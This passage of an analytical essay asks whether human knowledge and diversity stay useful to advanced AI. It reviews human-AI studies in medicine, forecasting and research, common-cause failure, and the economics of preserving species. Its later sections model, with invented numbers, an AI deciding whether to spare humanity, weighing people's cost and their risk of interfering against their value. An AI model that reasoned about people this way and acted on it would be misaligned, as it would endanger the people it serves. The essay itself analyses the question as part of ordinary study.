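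*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* divides knowledge into what only machines have, what only humans have and what they share. The paper is about passing machine knowledge to people, and chess grandmasters have learned strategic ideas from an AI after seeing only a few examples. But studies of people learning from machines cannot show whether any knowledge that only humans have is still useful to an AI.

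### Medicine

Doctors who use AI often do worse than the AI would have done alone. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose patients from written descriptions. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

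In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that a person and an AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of them tested AI systems much weaker than today's.

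Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, got a different result. They gave five language models 2,133 written cases that doctors around the world had already diagnosed online. Each doctor and model ranked possible diagnoses without seeing anyone else's list. The researchers then combined the lists by scoring each diagnosis. A diagnosis earned one point for being first on a list, half a point for being second, a third of a point for being third and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight that reflected how accurate that kind of source had been on other cases.

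Suppose the model has a weight of 1 and the doctor 0.7. The model ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the doctor ranks the clot first and doesn't mention pneumonia. Pneumonia gets 1 point. The clot gets 1.2, with 0.5 from the model for second place and 0.7 from the doctor, so the combined answer is the clot. If the doctor had suggested a cracked rib, which was not on the model's list, that diagnosis would have earned only 0.7 and pneumonia would have stayed first.

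Adding a doctor improved the diagnostic accuracy of all five models, although four of them were more accurate than the average doctor. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to doctors and models making different errors. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and in 30% to 38% of those cases an individual doctor had included it. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they were also less likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than two models that were both wrong.

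The two studies' results probably differ because of who decided how much weight to give each opinion. In the trial, the doctor saw the AI's answer and made the final decision. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor overrules it in 20. If she corrects five of its ten mistakes but replaces 15 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, only 80 diagnoses are correct. She knows things the AI doesn't, but makes the result worse by giving her own opinion too much weight. A formula with weights learned from earlier cases is much less likely to do this.

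Later evidence confirms that doctors are unreliable judges of AI advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who started with the wrong diagnosis corrected it with the AI's help 35.4% to 47.2% of the time. The improvement was greatest for diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. But some doctors gave up a correct diagnosis because the AI suggested a wrong one, so they no longer supplied the independent opinion that made pooling work.

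Pooling may not keep helping as AI improves. The models in Zöller's study included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, and doctors helped the best model least. Editors had also selected the cases and may have favoured interesting ones, so the paper treats its gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. But the doctors read the same text as the models, and a doctor who examines the patient may notice something that nobody has written down.

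### Forecasting

In a 2024 study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues showed two language models the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own predictions. This made the models 17% to 28% more accurate, but averaging each model's original forecast with the crowd's worked better, so the models too failed to make the best use of a second opinion when they made the final forecast.

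Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are a harder test for AI. In November 2025 the AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater reported that its forecasting system had matched expert human forecasters on one set of questions. On questions from busy markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecast with the price was more accurate than using the price alone. Because the market was still the stronger forecaster in that comparison, its price was likely to improve the AI's forecast.

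That result doesn't show whether a market price still improves the forecasts of the best AI systems of 2026. The answer would also become harder to interpret as AI systems place more bets, because the price would then reflect their opinions as well as people's. If people still add something, it may be local knowledge of the kind Hayek described.

### Research

In research, what people add depends heavily on whether somebody has already decided how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents look for training methods that would reduce unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever they say. The agents tested each method against benchmarks, revised it and tried again for up to 48 hours. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had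 worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had up to eight hours each.

On all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The AI's score was also the highest of about 150, some of which were high by luck. If 150 methods were equally good, the top score would typically exceed their true value by about 2.6 times the usual measurement error. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per problem, the excess would be about equal to that error.

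In another part of the study, the researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas did not help either. The agents' own methods were often very similar (98% of those for one problem belonged to the same family), but the researchers could change this by accepting only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The winning methods on two problems then scored 64 and 66 for novelty, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. In a separate test, one of these winning methods did much better and the other did worse.

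These findings support the substitution argument for problems of this kind, though every run behind them began with a survey of earlier research, most of it presumably by people. In one trial without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, down from 29.4% with it. A single trial is only suggestive, and this one concerns the value of what people have already written, so it doesn't show what new human ideas would add.

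Agents did much worse without a score to aim at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, along with six days, $3,000 of computing credit for the AI model and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference paper and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

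The agents proposed research directions close to the ones the human authors had taken, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their AI credit unspent.

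This is good evidence that these agents lacked judgement about when a question had been answered. A run with a different AI model on one of the questions failed in similar ways. But the evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also did not test researchers who were new to the questions under the same six-day limit, and some of them might have failed too. More capable models have since appeared.

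Compared with Chen's study, the main thing missing was a measure of success. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents find promising methods and people refine them. They also point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or nobody has thought them worth measuring, so the agents have nothing to improve.

### A disputed discovery

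In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced a discovery that it said Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for interesting examples of one type of enzyme. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, they found more than 200,000 genes for it and picked out 20 for a closer look. One copy noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside the gene for an enzyme and the gene for an unknown protein. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reported that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system. Nobody yet knows what that system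 does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had already found essentially the same thing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that the group had studied these enzymes for four years and shared unpublished work with Claude. It also reported that Anthropic denied training on users' transcripts. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre said he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the company's description suggested. He told Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) that Claude had received a narrow problem and data that experts had already prepared.

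Other scientists disagree about how much credit Claude deserves. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told Scripps News that Claude had received a broad instruction and had to judge for itself what was interesting, which he called a real change. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

If unpublished work did reach the model, people supplied information that the AI could not have found in public sources. If Mestre's preferred explanation is right, they supplied a good place to look. But if Claude found the system independently, the overlap weakens the argument from human variety, because two very different kinds of searcher would have made the same discovery and the AI would not have needed the people's help.

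### Three kinds of contribution

What people add in these cases falls into three kinds: different errors, private information and choice of questions.

*Different errors* matter when a person and an AI have the same facts but make different mistakes, as in Zöller's study. This contribution has shrunk most clearly. In chess, it was enough to beat the strongest computer in 2005, but by the 2020s it was hard to detect. In medicine, the evidence compares models of different quality at one time, but it suggests the same trend because doctors helped the best model least.

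*Private information* is what a person knows and the AI doesn't, such as how a patient's skin feels or what a trader has heard. A more intelligent AI would still lack this information until it had access to it. Mestre told Sabah, for example, that Claude could reach parts of his research files and his team's messages through software extensions.

*Choice of questions* includes deciding what to investigate and what would count as an answer. People chose the enzymes in Anthropic's search, the benchmarks in Chen's study and the research questions in Kirgis's, largely because they ran the projects. Chen's agents gained nothing when people chose their starting direction, so part of this role has shrunk. None of the three studies had an AI choose the overall problem, so they can't show that people choose better.

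### What a fall to zero would look like

As an AI improves, people will correct fewer of its mistakes because it makes fewer, even if they still think differently from it. To separate this effect from people coming to think more like the AI, researchers should also record how often a person is right when the AI is wrong. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 cases each time.

| System | Mistakes by the AI | Mistakes on which a person is right | Share |
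|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| Later AI, if people still err differently | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Later AI, if people fail on the same cases | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |

In the second row, people differ from the AI as much as before but have fewer mistakes to correct. They might still be worth consulting if each mistake would kill someone. In the third row, they add almost nothing, even though the AI is no more accurate than in the second. Therefore, if the share fell with each new generation of AI, and also fell below what a second attempt by the AI would achieve, that would be the clearest sign that this contribution was disappearing.

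It would be difficult to show that the share of an AI's mistakes on which people are right had reached exactly zero. If people were right on none of 60 mistakes, the true share could still be about 5%, because people with a 5% chance of being right each time would get all 60 wrong about one time in 20. An AI that was wrong in 4% of cases would have to work through about 1,500 cases to make 60 mistakes, and one that was wrong once in 1,000 would need about 60,000.

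The other two contributions need different tests. To test for private information, researchers could give the AI every record and measurement the person has and see whether her advantage disappeared. To test the choice of questions, they could ask people and AI systems to propose research projects, carry out a random selection from each, and have experts judge the results years later without knowing who had proposed what. If the best results no longer included any from human proposals, people would no longer be adding anything by choosing questions, at least by those experts' standards.

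## Whether human minds would make an AI civilisation more resilient

People who no longer improved an AI civilisation's everyday work might still be useful if all its systems failed at once. Their usefulness would depend on what caused the failure and whether it also left people unable to act.

### Why copies are poor insurance

Suppose a hospital controls its ventilators with three identical computers, any one of which can do the job. Each has a 0.01 probability of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, all three fail on the same day with probability 0.01³, or once in a million days.

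Identical computers often fail for the same reason, such as a faulty update they all install. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*, and the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines it as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". When the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, assesses how serious a fault at a power plant was, the potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk it finds.

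Suppose a tenth of each computer's failures come from a cause that stops every copy. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.001, and each computer also fails on its own with probability 0.009. With n copies, the chance that all of them fail is about

0.001 + 0.009ⁿ.

With three copies this is about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than if the failures were independent. Adding more copies barely helps, because the first term doesn't depend on n. The table shows what the hospital would gain from different additions, assuming the shared cause does not affect a system of another kind.

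| Added to the three copies | Days per million on which everything fails |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000.7 |
| A fourth copy | 1,000.0 |
| A different system that works half the time | 500 |
| A different system as reliable as the copies | 10 |

A poor system of a different kind is a far better backup than another good copy. A nurse who squeezes an air bag by hand is a worse ventilator than the machine, but a faulty update that disables the machine can't stop her. Her value as a backup depends on how likely she is to be able to do the job once the computers have failed. Being unlike a computer doesn't help if she is at home that day or has never learned how.

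### Separate origins, shared mistakes

One way to avoid common-cause failure is to have separate teams build each system. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether this works in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to write a program that decided whether radar echoes justified launching an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

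Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed on each of two inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared faults found in a first analysis all involved students from both universities. The programs were short and most of the students had little experience, so Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. Supporters of the method objected to the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the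 Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

People can make the same mistakes without copying one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, and that every program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 2,500 of every million inputs, compared with 25 per million if their failures were independent.

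AI systems also share mistakes of this kind. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many of the agents used the wrong circle to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size.

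Variety still helped, as a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which a vote easily overrules. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 problems and found a smaller benefit. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement.

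Systems made separately, whether by people or by AI, can therefore still fail together. Systems made by two groups that work in very different ways may do so less often, because the groups may find different inputs hard. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested this by pairing programs people had written before language models existed with programs written by 14 recent models. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed.

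One task was to decide whether one number divides the product of all the whole numbers up to another. Among programs that failed about once in 100,000 tests on average, a pair written by two people failed 212 times less often than a single program, a pair written by AI models failed 119 times less often, and a mixed pair, with one program by a person and one by an AI model, failed 407 times less often. Mixed pairs did best in nearly all the comparisons, and in some they failed together less often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

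This is some of the most direct evidence that people can serve as the different system. But the tasks were simple contest puzzles, and programmers who now work with AI may make mistakes more like the AI's. Almeida and colleagues also found that, on another puzzle, pairing an AI program in C++ with one in Java reduced failures about nine times as much as pairing AI programs at random. An AI civilisation would probably try smaller changes like this before it turned to people.

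When two programs disagree and either may be right, having both is also useful only if somebody can tell which one to believe or the system can stop safely. In Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control its signals and turned the lights red whenever they disagreed. A person could be useful to an AI as the same kind of alarm, even if she was usually wrong, as long as stopping to check didn't take too much time or other resources.

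### Two monocultures that failed

In the 1960s, American seed companies came to rely on a type of corn known as Texas cytoplasm. To produce hybrid seed, they had to stop one parent plant from pollinating itself, which had meant removing its tassels by hand. Plants with Texas cytoplasm made no pollen, so they didn't need detasseling. The relevant genes are in the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and plants inherit them from their mothers, so hybrids that differed in many other ways could share this trait.

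In 1970 a new strain of a fungus attacked corn plants that shared a particular trait. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at 15% of the crop, or US$1.0 billion. Drought caused some of that year's fall in yields. According to Pataky, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, the crop was nearly uniformly susceptible because of several changes, each of which had solved a particular production problem.

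Don Duvick, the chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer, said in MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known about the weakness. There had been some warning, though. In an earlier trial with a related disease, described in a University of Wisconsin-Madison history (2025), researchers planted corn that was genetically identical except for the cytoplasm, and only the plants with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible.

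Seed companies solved the problem by going back to a less efficient kind of corn, whose tassels workers had to remove by hand (NDSU, *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*). These hybrids did not perform as well, but they resisted the fungus. The epidemic lasted only one year (*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, 2024). Seed companies could recover that quickly because they still had other plants and workers who could remove tassels.

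Computers can fail much faster than crops. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that it crashed about 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines but including many at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working.

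Many of the affected computers crashed every time they started, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) credits round-the-clock work by customers and partners, and says that about 99% of the computers running its Windows software were back online ten days later. The outage is a good example of people restoring machines that could not restore themselves. But the technicians worked with these computers every day, had instructions from the manufacturer, and could still get food and other basic supplies.

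### Harm without a disaster

Reliance on one system can also do harm even when the system works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that two firms can make worse decisions overall if both switch to the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own judgement.

Suppose two hospitals each want to hire one surgeon from the same four applicants, only one of whom is excellent. An algorithm ranks the excellent one first 60% of the time, while each hospital's own panel does so 50% of the time. When she isn't ranked first, she is equally likely to be second, third or fourth. The hospitals choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list.

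If both use the algorithm, they have the same list, so one of them hires her only if she is first or second on it. The chance of this is 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 73%. If both use their own panels, the hospital that chooses first hires her half the time. When it doesn't, the other hospital's panel has made its own ranking and has about a 56% chance of picking her. The chance that one of them hires her is then about 78%.

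Each hospital nevertheless has a reason to use the algorithm, whatever the other does. The table shows a hospital's chance of hiring the excellent surgeon, averaged over the case where it chooses first and the case where it chooses second.

| | If the other uses the algorithm | If the other uses its panel |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the algorithm | 36.7% | 46.1% |
| It uses its own panel | 36.1% | 38.9% |

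Both hospitals therefore adopt the algorithm, and each ends up with a 36.7% chance when it could have had 38.9%.

The effect is small here and occurs only when the algorithm is just slightly better than the panels. If the algorithm ranked the excellent surgeon first 70% of the time, hospitals that shared it would find her 80% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which studies a related hiring market, concludes that monoculture in that market does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. An AI civilisation that coordinated its decisions could also avoid the problem by making a new ranking for the second hospital. It would need people for this only if all its own rankings tended to miss the same applicants.

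### Keeping diversity in storage

A fallback doesn't have to be in daily use, so it may be enough to store one. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, holds frozen duplicates of seeds from gene banks around the world. ICARDA, a research centre for farming in dry regions, deposited duplicates there from its main collection near Aleppo in Syria. After the civil war cut its scientists off from that collection, they made the vault's first withdrawal in 2015, taking back about 38,000 samples. They grew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco, and in 2017 they began returning fresh ones to Svalbard.

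The vault shows that diversity can be worth storing even if nobody can predict which disaster will make it necessary. It also suggests that storing diversity can be better than keeping it in use, because a freezer takes up far less land than farms growing every variety. An AI could similarly store human writings, or perhaps scans of human brains, instead of keeping a living human population.

But the seeds were useful only because scientists knew how to grow them and had somewhere to do it. An archive of human thought would also need someone or something to read it and act on it. Frozen seeds also don't adapt. A variety that went into the vault in 2008 has had no chance to evolve resistance to a fungus that appeared later, while plants in a field might have. Similarly, an archive of human writing can't adapt to problems that arise after it is made.

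### Whether people would be the different system

In some respects people are a very good fallback for computers, because no faulty update, computer virus or human disease can directly harm both. People can also have children without chip factories, which depend on specialised machines and very pure materials from many suppliers. If a disaster destroyed the factories, computers that wore out would have no replacements. But raising and training a person takes about twenty years, so having children would help in a long recovery but not in an emergency.

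Because people learn from their own lives, they might also avoid a mistake that all the AI systems had made, unless the systems had picked it up from human writing.

The main objection is that people in an AI civilisation might depend on the systems they were supposed to replace. If AI systems ran the farms, the water supply and the deliveries, a failure that stopped the AI would also stop the food supply. The residents of a large city would then have a few days to find something to eat, and would probably be too busy looking for food to repair the computers.

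People might also have forgotten how to do the work themselves. A water engineer who has not opened a valve by hand for thirty years may not remember which one to open, and her successor may never have learned. If AI systems did all computer repairs for a generation, the successors of the technicians who repaired computers after the CrowdStrike outage would have no practice.

Finally, people might be unable to understand what was broken. A superintelligence could design chips and programs that no human engineer could follow. This would matter less for simple repairs, such as replacing a fuse or restarting a generator. It would be a serious problem if all the AI systems had the same subtle fault in their reasoning, because people might not even notice it.

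Suppose that when all the AI systems fail, there is an 80% chance that enough people have food and water. If they do, there is a 50% chance that some of them still have the necessary skills, and if so, a 25% chance that they understand the fault well enough to repair it. With these problems combined, people would succeed 10% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25). As the fallback in the hospital example, they would reduce the days of total failure from about 1,000 per million to about 900. That is poor for a fallback, but the improvement is more than 100 times what a fourth copy would provide.

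These chances are invented. An AI could raise the real ones by letting some communities run their own farms and wells, and by regularly switching off its systems so that people can practise living without them. But people who could live without the AI would also be better able to resist it.

Differences between people would matter too, because people also have common-cause failures. If every repair crew had taken the same course, they might all misread a diagram in the same way. It would be safer to have several communities with different crops, tools and training, although Knight and Leveson's students showed that people who work apart can still make the same mistake.

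### Cheaper fallbacks

An AI would compare people with other fallbacks, such as an older AI model on a computer with its own power supply and no network connection. A faulty update could not reach this model, and it would use almost no resources while switched off. Its main weakness is that AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so it might share the error that had misled its successors. It might also need robots to make repairs, and the robots might have failed as well.

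People add less resilience when the other fallbacks are better. Suppose an isolated older model would restore the AI civilisation half the time, reducing the days of total failure from 1,000 per million to 500. People with an independent 10% chance of success would bring this down to 450, preventing 50 days of failure instead of the 100 they would have prevented without the older model. They would add even less if they tended to succeed only when the older model also did.

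However, the AI could not be sure that its other fallbacks would fail independently of its main systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million trials, for example, an engineer would need about three million trials without a failure, and nobody could test a civilisation's fallbacks against collapse that many times.

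An AI that could not test for shared weaknesses would have some reason to keep a fallback as unlike itself as possible. At present, people are probably the best candidate. They have survived ice ages and plagues without computers, and no machine has a comparable record. But people in an AI civilisation might no longer know how to live without computers.

People and archives would probably work better together than separately, as the seeds and the scientists did. A crew might not need to understand a superintelligence if it could start an older model that did and that could direct the repairs. This would make the crew's job much easier, but it would also require fewer people and less varied skills. If each crew numbered a thousand people including families, a hundred crews on different continents would total only 100,000, about one in 80,000 of the people alive today.

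## When a more capable system would preserve human diversity

Even 100,000 people need land and food that an AI could use for something else. Whether it kept them, or many more, would depend on what it had to give up and what else it cared about. Conservationists face similar choices because they cannot save every species, and economists have worked out some rules for making those choices.

### Choosing what to save

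Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined a Noah whose ark is too small for every species. A place on the ark makes a species more likely to survive, and the size of the ark stands for a limited budget. Noah gives each species a score,

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C,

where D is its distinctiveness, U is its direct usefulness or appeal, ΔP is how much a place on the ark raises its chance of survival, and C is what the place costs. He takes the species with the highest score, then the next, and continues until the ark is full. According to Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, the rule has led to changes in how New Zealand spends its conservation money.

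Distinctiveness depends on what else is likely to survive. Weitzman compared species to libraries, and Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) repeats his example of two libraries with a 99% and a 1% chance of surviving. Suppose each has 100 books of its own and 100 that both hold, and Noah can raise only one library's chance, by one percentage point. Helping the safer library saves 1.99 books on average, while helping the other saves only 1.01, because the shared books will almost certainly survive in the safer one. In the same way, if an AI's archives and designed minds were nearly certain to survive, people would be distinctive only for what the archives and designed minds lacked.

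When an AI is deciding whether to spare people, D depends on whether it could reproduce their ways of thinking, and U depends on whether their answers are still better than its own. ΔP is how much more likely people are to survive if the AI spares them than if it takes whatever it wants. C includes the land and energy people use and the risk that they would interfere.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a D of 30 and a U of 10, and that sparing them takes 4 units of energy and raises their chance of survival by 0.8. Their score is (30 + 10) × 0.8 / 4, or 8. A population of designed minds has a D of 15 and a U of 5, and making it takes 2 units. It will exist only if the AI makes it, so making it raises its chance of existing from 0 to 1, and its score is (15 + 5) × 1 / 2, or 10. The AI makes the designed minds first, even though people are worth twice as much to it.

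It may still keep people afterwards. A second population of designed minds might resemble the first, and if its D were only 7, its score would be 6 and people would come next. But if every new batch of machines had a U of 20, its score could never fall below 10, and machines would displace people however similar the machines became. This would happen with an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, because another computer always calculates more of them. People are therefore more likely to be kept by an AI that gains less and less from each extra machine.

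Courtois and colleagues think the rule suits a zoo or a gene bank better than a wild habitat, because it ignores how species affect one another. A predator might score higher than its prey, for example, but protecting the prey could help both. Such effects could easily decide whether the AI would preserve people. Whether people were more likely to repair the system or to sabotage it could matter more than anything they knew. Suppose the AI values its own civilisation at 10,000 on the scale where people are worth 40. If their presence made that civilisation 0.4 percentage points less likely to survive, the expected loss of 40 would cancel everything they contributed. If they made it 0.4 points more likely to survive, their value would double.

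### Waiting before a permanent loss

An AI that did not know what people were worth would have some reason to put off deciding whether to preserve them. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this kind of decision for natural land. An authority that leaves a wild valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. If the authority expects to learn more about the valley's worth, waiting has an additional value. The OECD calls this *quasi-option value* and describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

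Suppose an AI would gain 10 units by taking people's land and energy now, or 9 if it waited a century. There is a 10% chance that during the century it will discover that keeping people is worth 50, and otherwise it will find that they are worth nothing. If it had to choose today between taking the resources and keeping people for good, it would take them, because keeping people is worth only 5 on average. If it waits, it can expect

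0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 9 = 13.1,

so it should wait. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of the discovery is above about 2.4%.

This is the sound part of Morris's argument that an AI should not destroy what it does not understand. But in nine cases out of ten, the AI in the example would take the resources a century later. An AI that learned quickly might wait only a few years.

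Arrow and Fisher's argument has other limits. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that they assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But an AI might learn about people faster by covering their farms with computers and using these to simulate people. Development can also be partial, and Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that this possibility changes some of the conclusions. An AI could take most of the land and keep a few thousand people in case they turned out to matter.

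A more capable system might also think human extinction was reversible if it had stored human cells and could raise new people from them. That would bring back the species, but perhaps not what its members had known. A child raised by machines from a frozen embryo would have no older relatives to teach her local knowledge, such as where a river had flooded.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

Waiting is easier to justify if it costs very little. Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc of sunlight, and at its distance d from the Sun the light has spread over a sphere. Its share is therefore

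πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or less than half a billionth. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of its power.

Some people conclude that an AI would need to care about humanity only slightly to let it survive. If it were willing to give up a millionth of the Sun's output for human survival, letting sunlight reach Earth would use only about 1/2,000 of that amount. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligences might care about people to some small degree.

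Others have gone further, claiming that the solar system is so large that even an AI with no concern for people would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky replied that the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is like $77 out of a $170 billion fortune, and the owner of such a fortune will not send $77 to any stranger who asks. He could easily afford to, but his wealth does not make him want to. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, it would run out after fewer than three billion purchases, and there are far more things than that to spend it on.

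Critics replied that very rich people do give to charity. But these donors choose causes that matter to them, so the reply supports Christiano's argument about slight concern and offers little support for the claim about indifferent AIs. Yudkowsky's comparison answers that claim well and was not meant as an answer to Christiano.

It also assumes that the AI has a use for all the light. An AI that needed only a few gigawatts could leave Earth alone without caring about it. Yudkowsky thinks companies would keep building more ambitious systems than this, because those could do more profitable work. He adds that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to save effort.

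An AI that cared only slightly about people might also satisfy that concern with little energy. At about 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need about 800 gigawatts, leaving aside what is lost in growing their food. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth. An AI that cared a little about keeping people alive, and not at all about how they lived, could house everyone in sealed halls and use the rest of the light itself. The amount of sunlight it would have to give up therefore matters only if it wants people to live roughly as they do now.

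### Trade without a living wage

The principle of comparative advantage implies that people and an AI could both gain if people traded their work for sunlight. It does not guarantee that a person would receive enough to live on.

A human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy a day. If a machine can do a day of someone's work with one kilowatt-hour, and the AI can make as many machines as it has the power to run, it will offer at most one kilowatt-hour for that work. That is less than a body needs, so a person with nothing else to live on would starve, though a person with her own farm would still be better off selling her labour.

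The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he argues that people could have plenty of well-paid work even if AI were better than them at everything. He stresses that this is possible, not guaranteed, and that it requires a limit on the amount of AI that doesn't also limit people, such as a shortage of computing power. In his example, a unit of computing power could produce $1,000 of medical work in an hour, compared with $200 for a human doctor. But the same unit could produce $2,000 of electrical engineering, so it makes sense to use it for engineering and have the human see the patient.

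This kind of shortage would also change the result for the worker without a farm. If each machine could earn 20 kilowatt-hours a day doing something else, the AI would offer her a wage of up to about 20 kilowatt-hours a day rather than use a machine for her job.

Some of Smith's readers objected that computing power would become extremely cheap. He replied that a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it, so there would always be some tasks not worth using it on. That is correct as long as something other than energy and land limits the supply of computing power. If the AI could turn energy and land into more machines, it would keep building them until an extra machine earned little more than it cost to make and run. The maximum it would pay a worker would then fall again.

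Smith accepts that this could happen, and gives the example of horses. Their feed had become cheaper by the time motor vehicles arrived, but the land for their stables and the time people spent looking after them had more profitable uses. Yudkowsky uses the same example, so the two disagree less about economics than about what would happen if people could no longer pay for energy. Smith expects governments to limit AI's use of resources or tax its owners. But he assumes that humans own the AI, and in a mature AI civilisation the AI might well own itself, which is one of the worries he lists.

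Even a good wage would protect people only as workers, whether or not they thought differently from one another.

### What would be kept

An AI with a reason to preserve something of humanity could do so in at least four ways.

| What it keeps | What this could supply | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Evidence of how one evolved species behaved, and the arguments people have already made | Answers to new questions |
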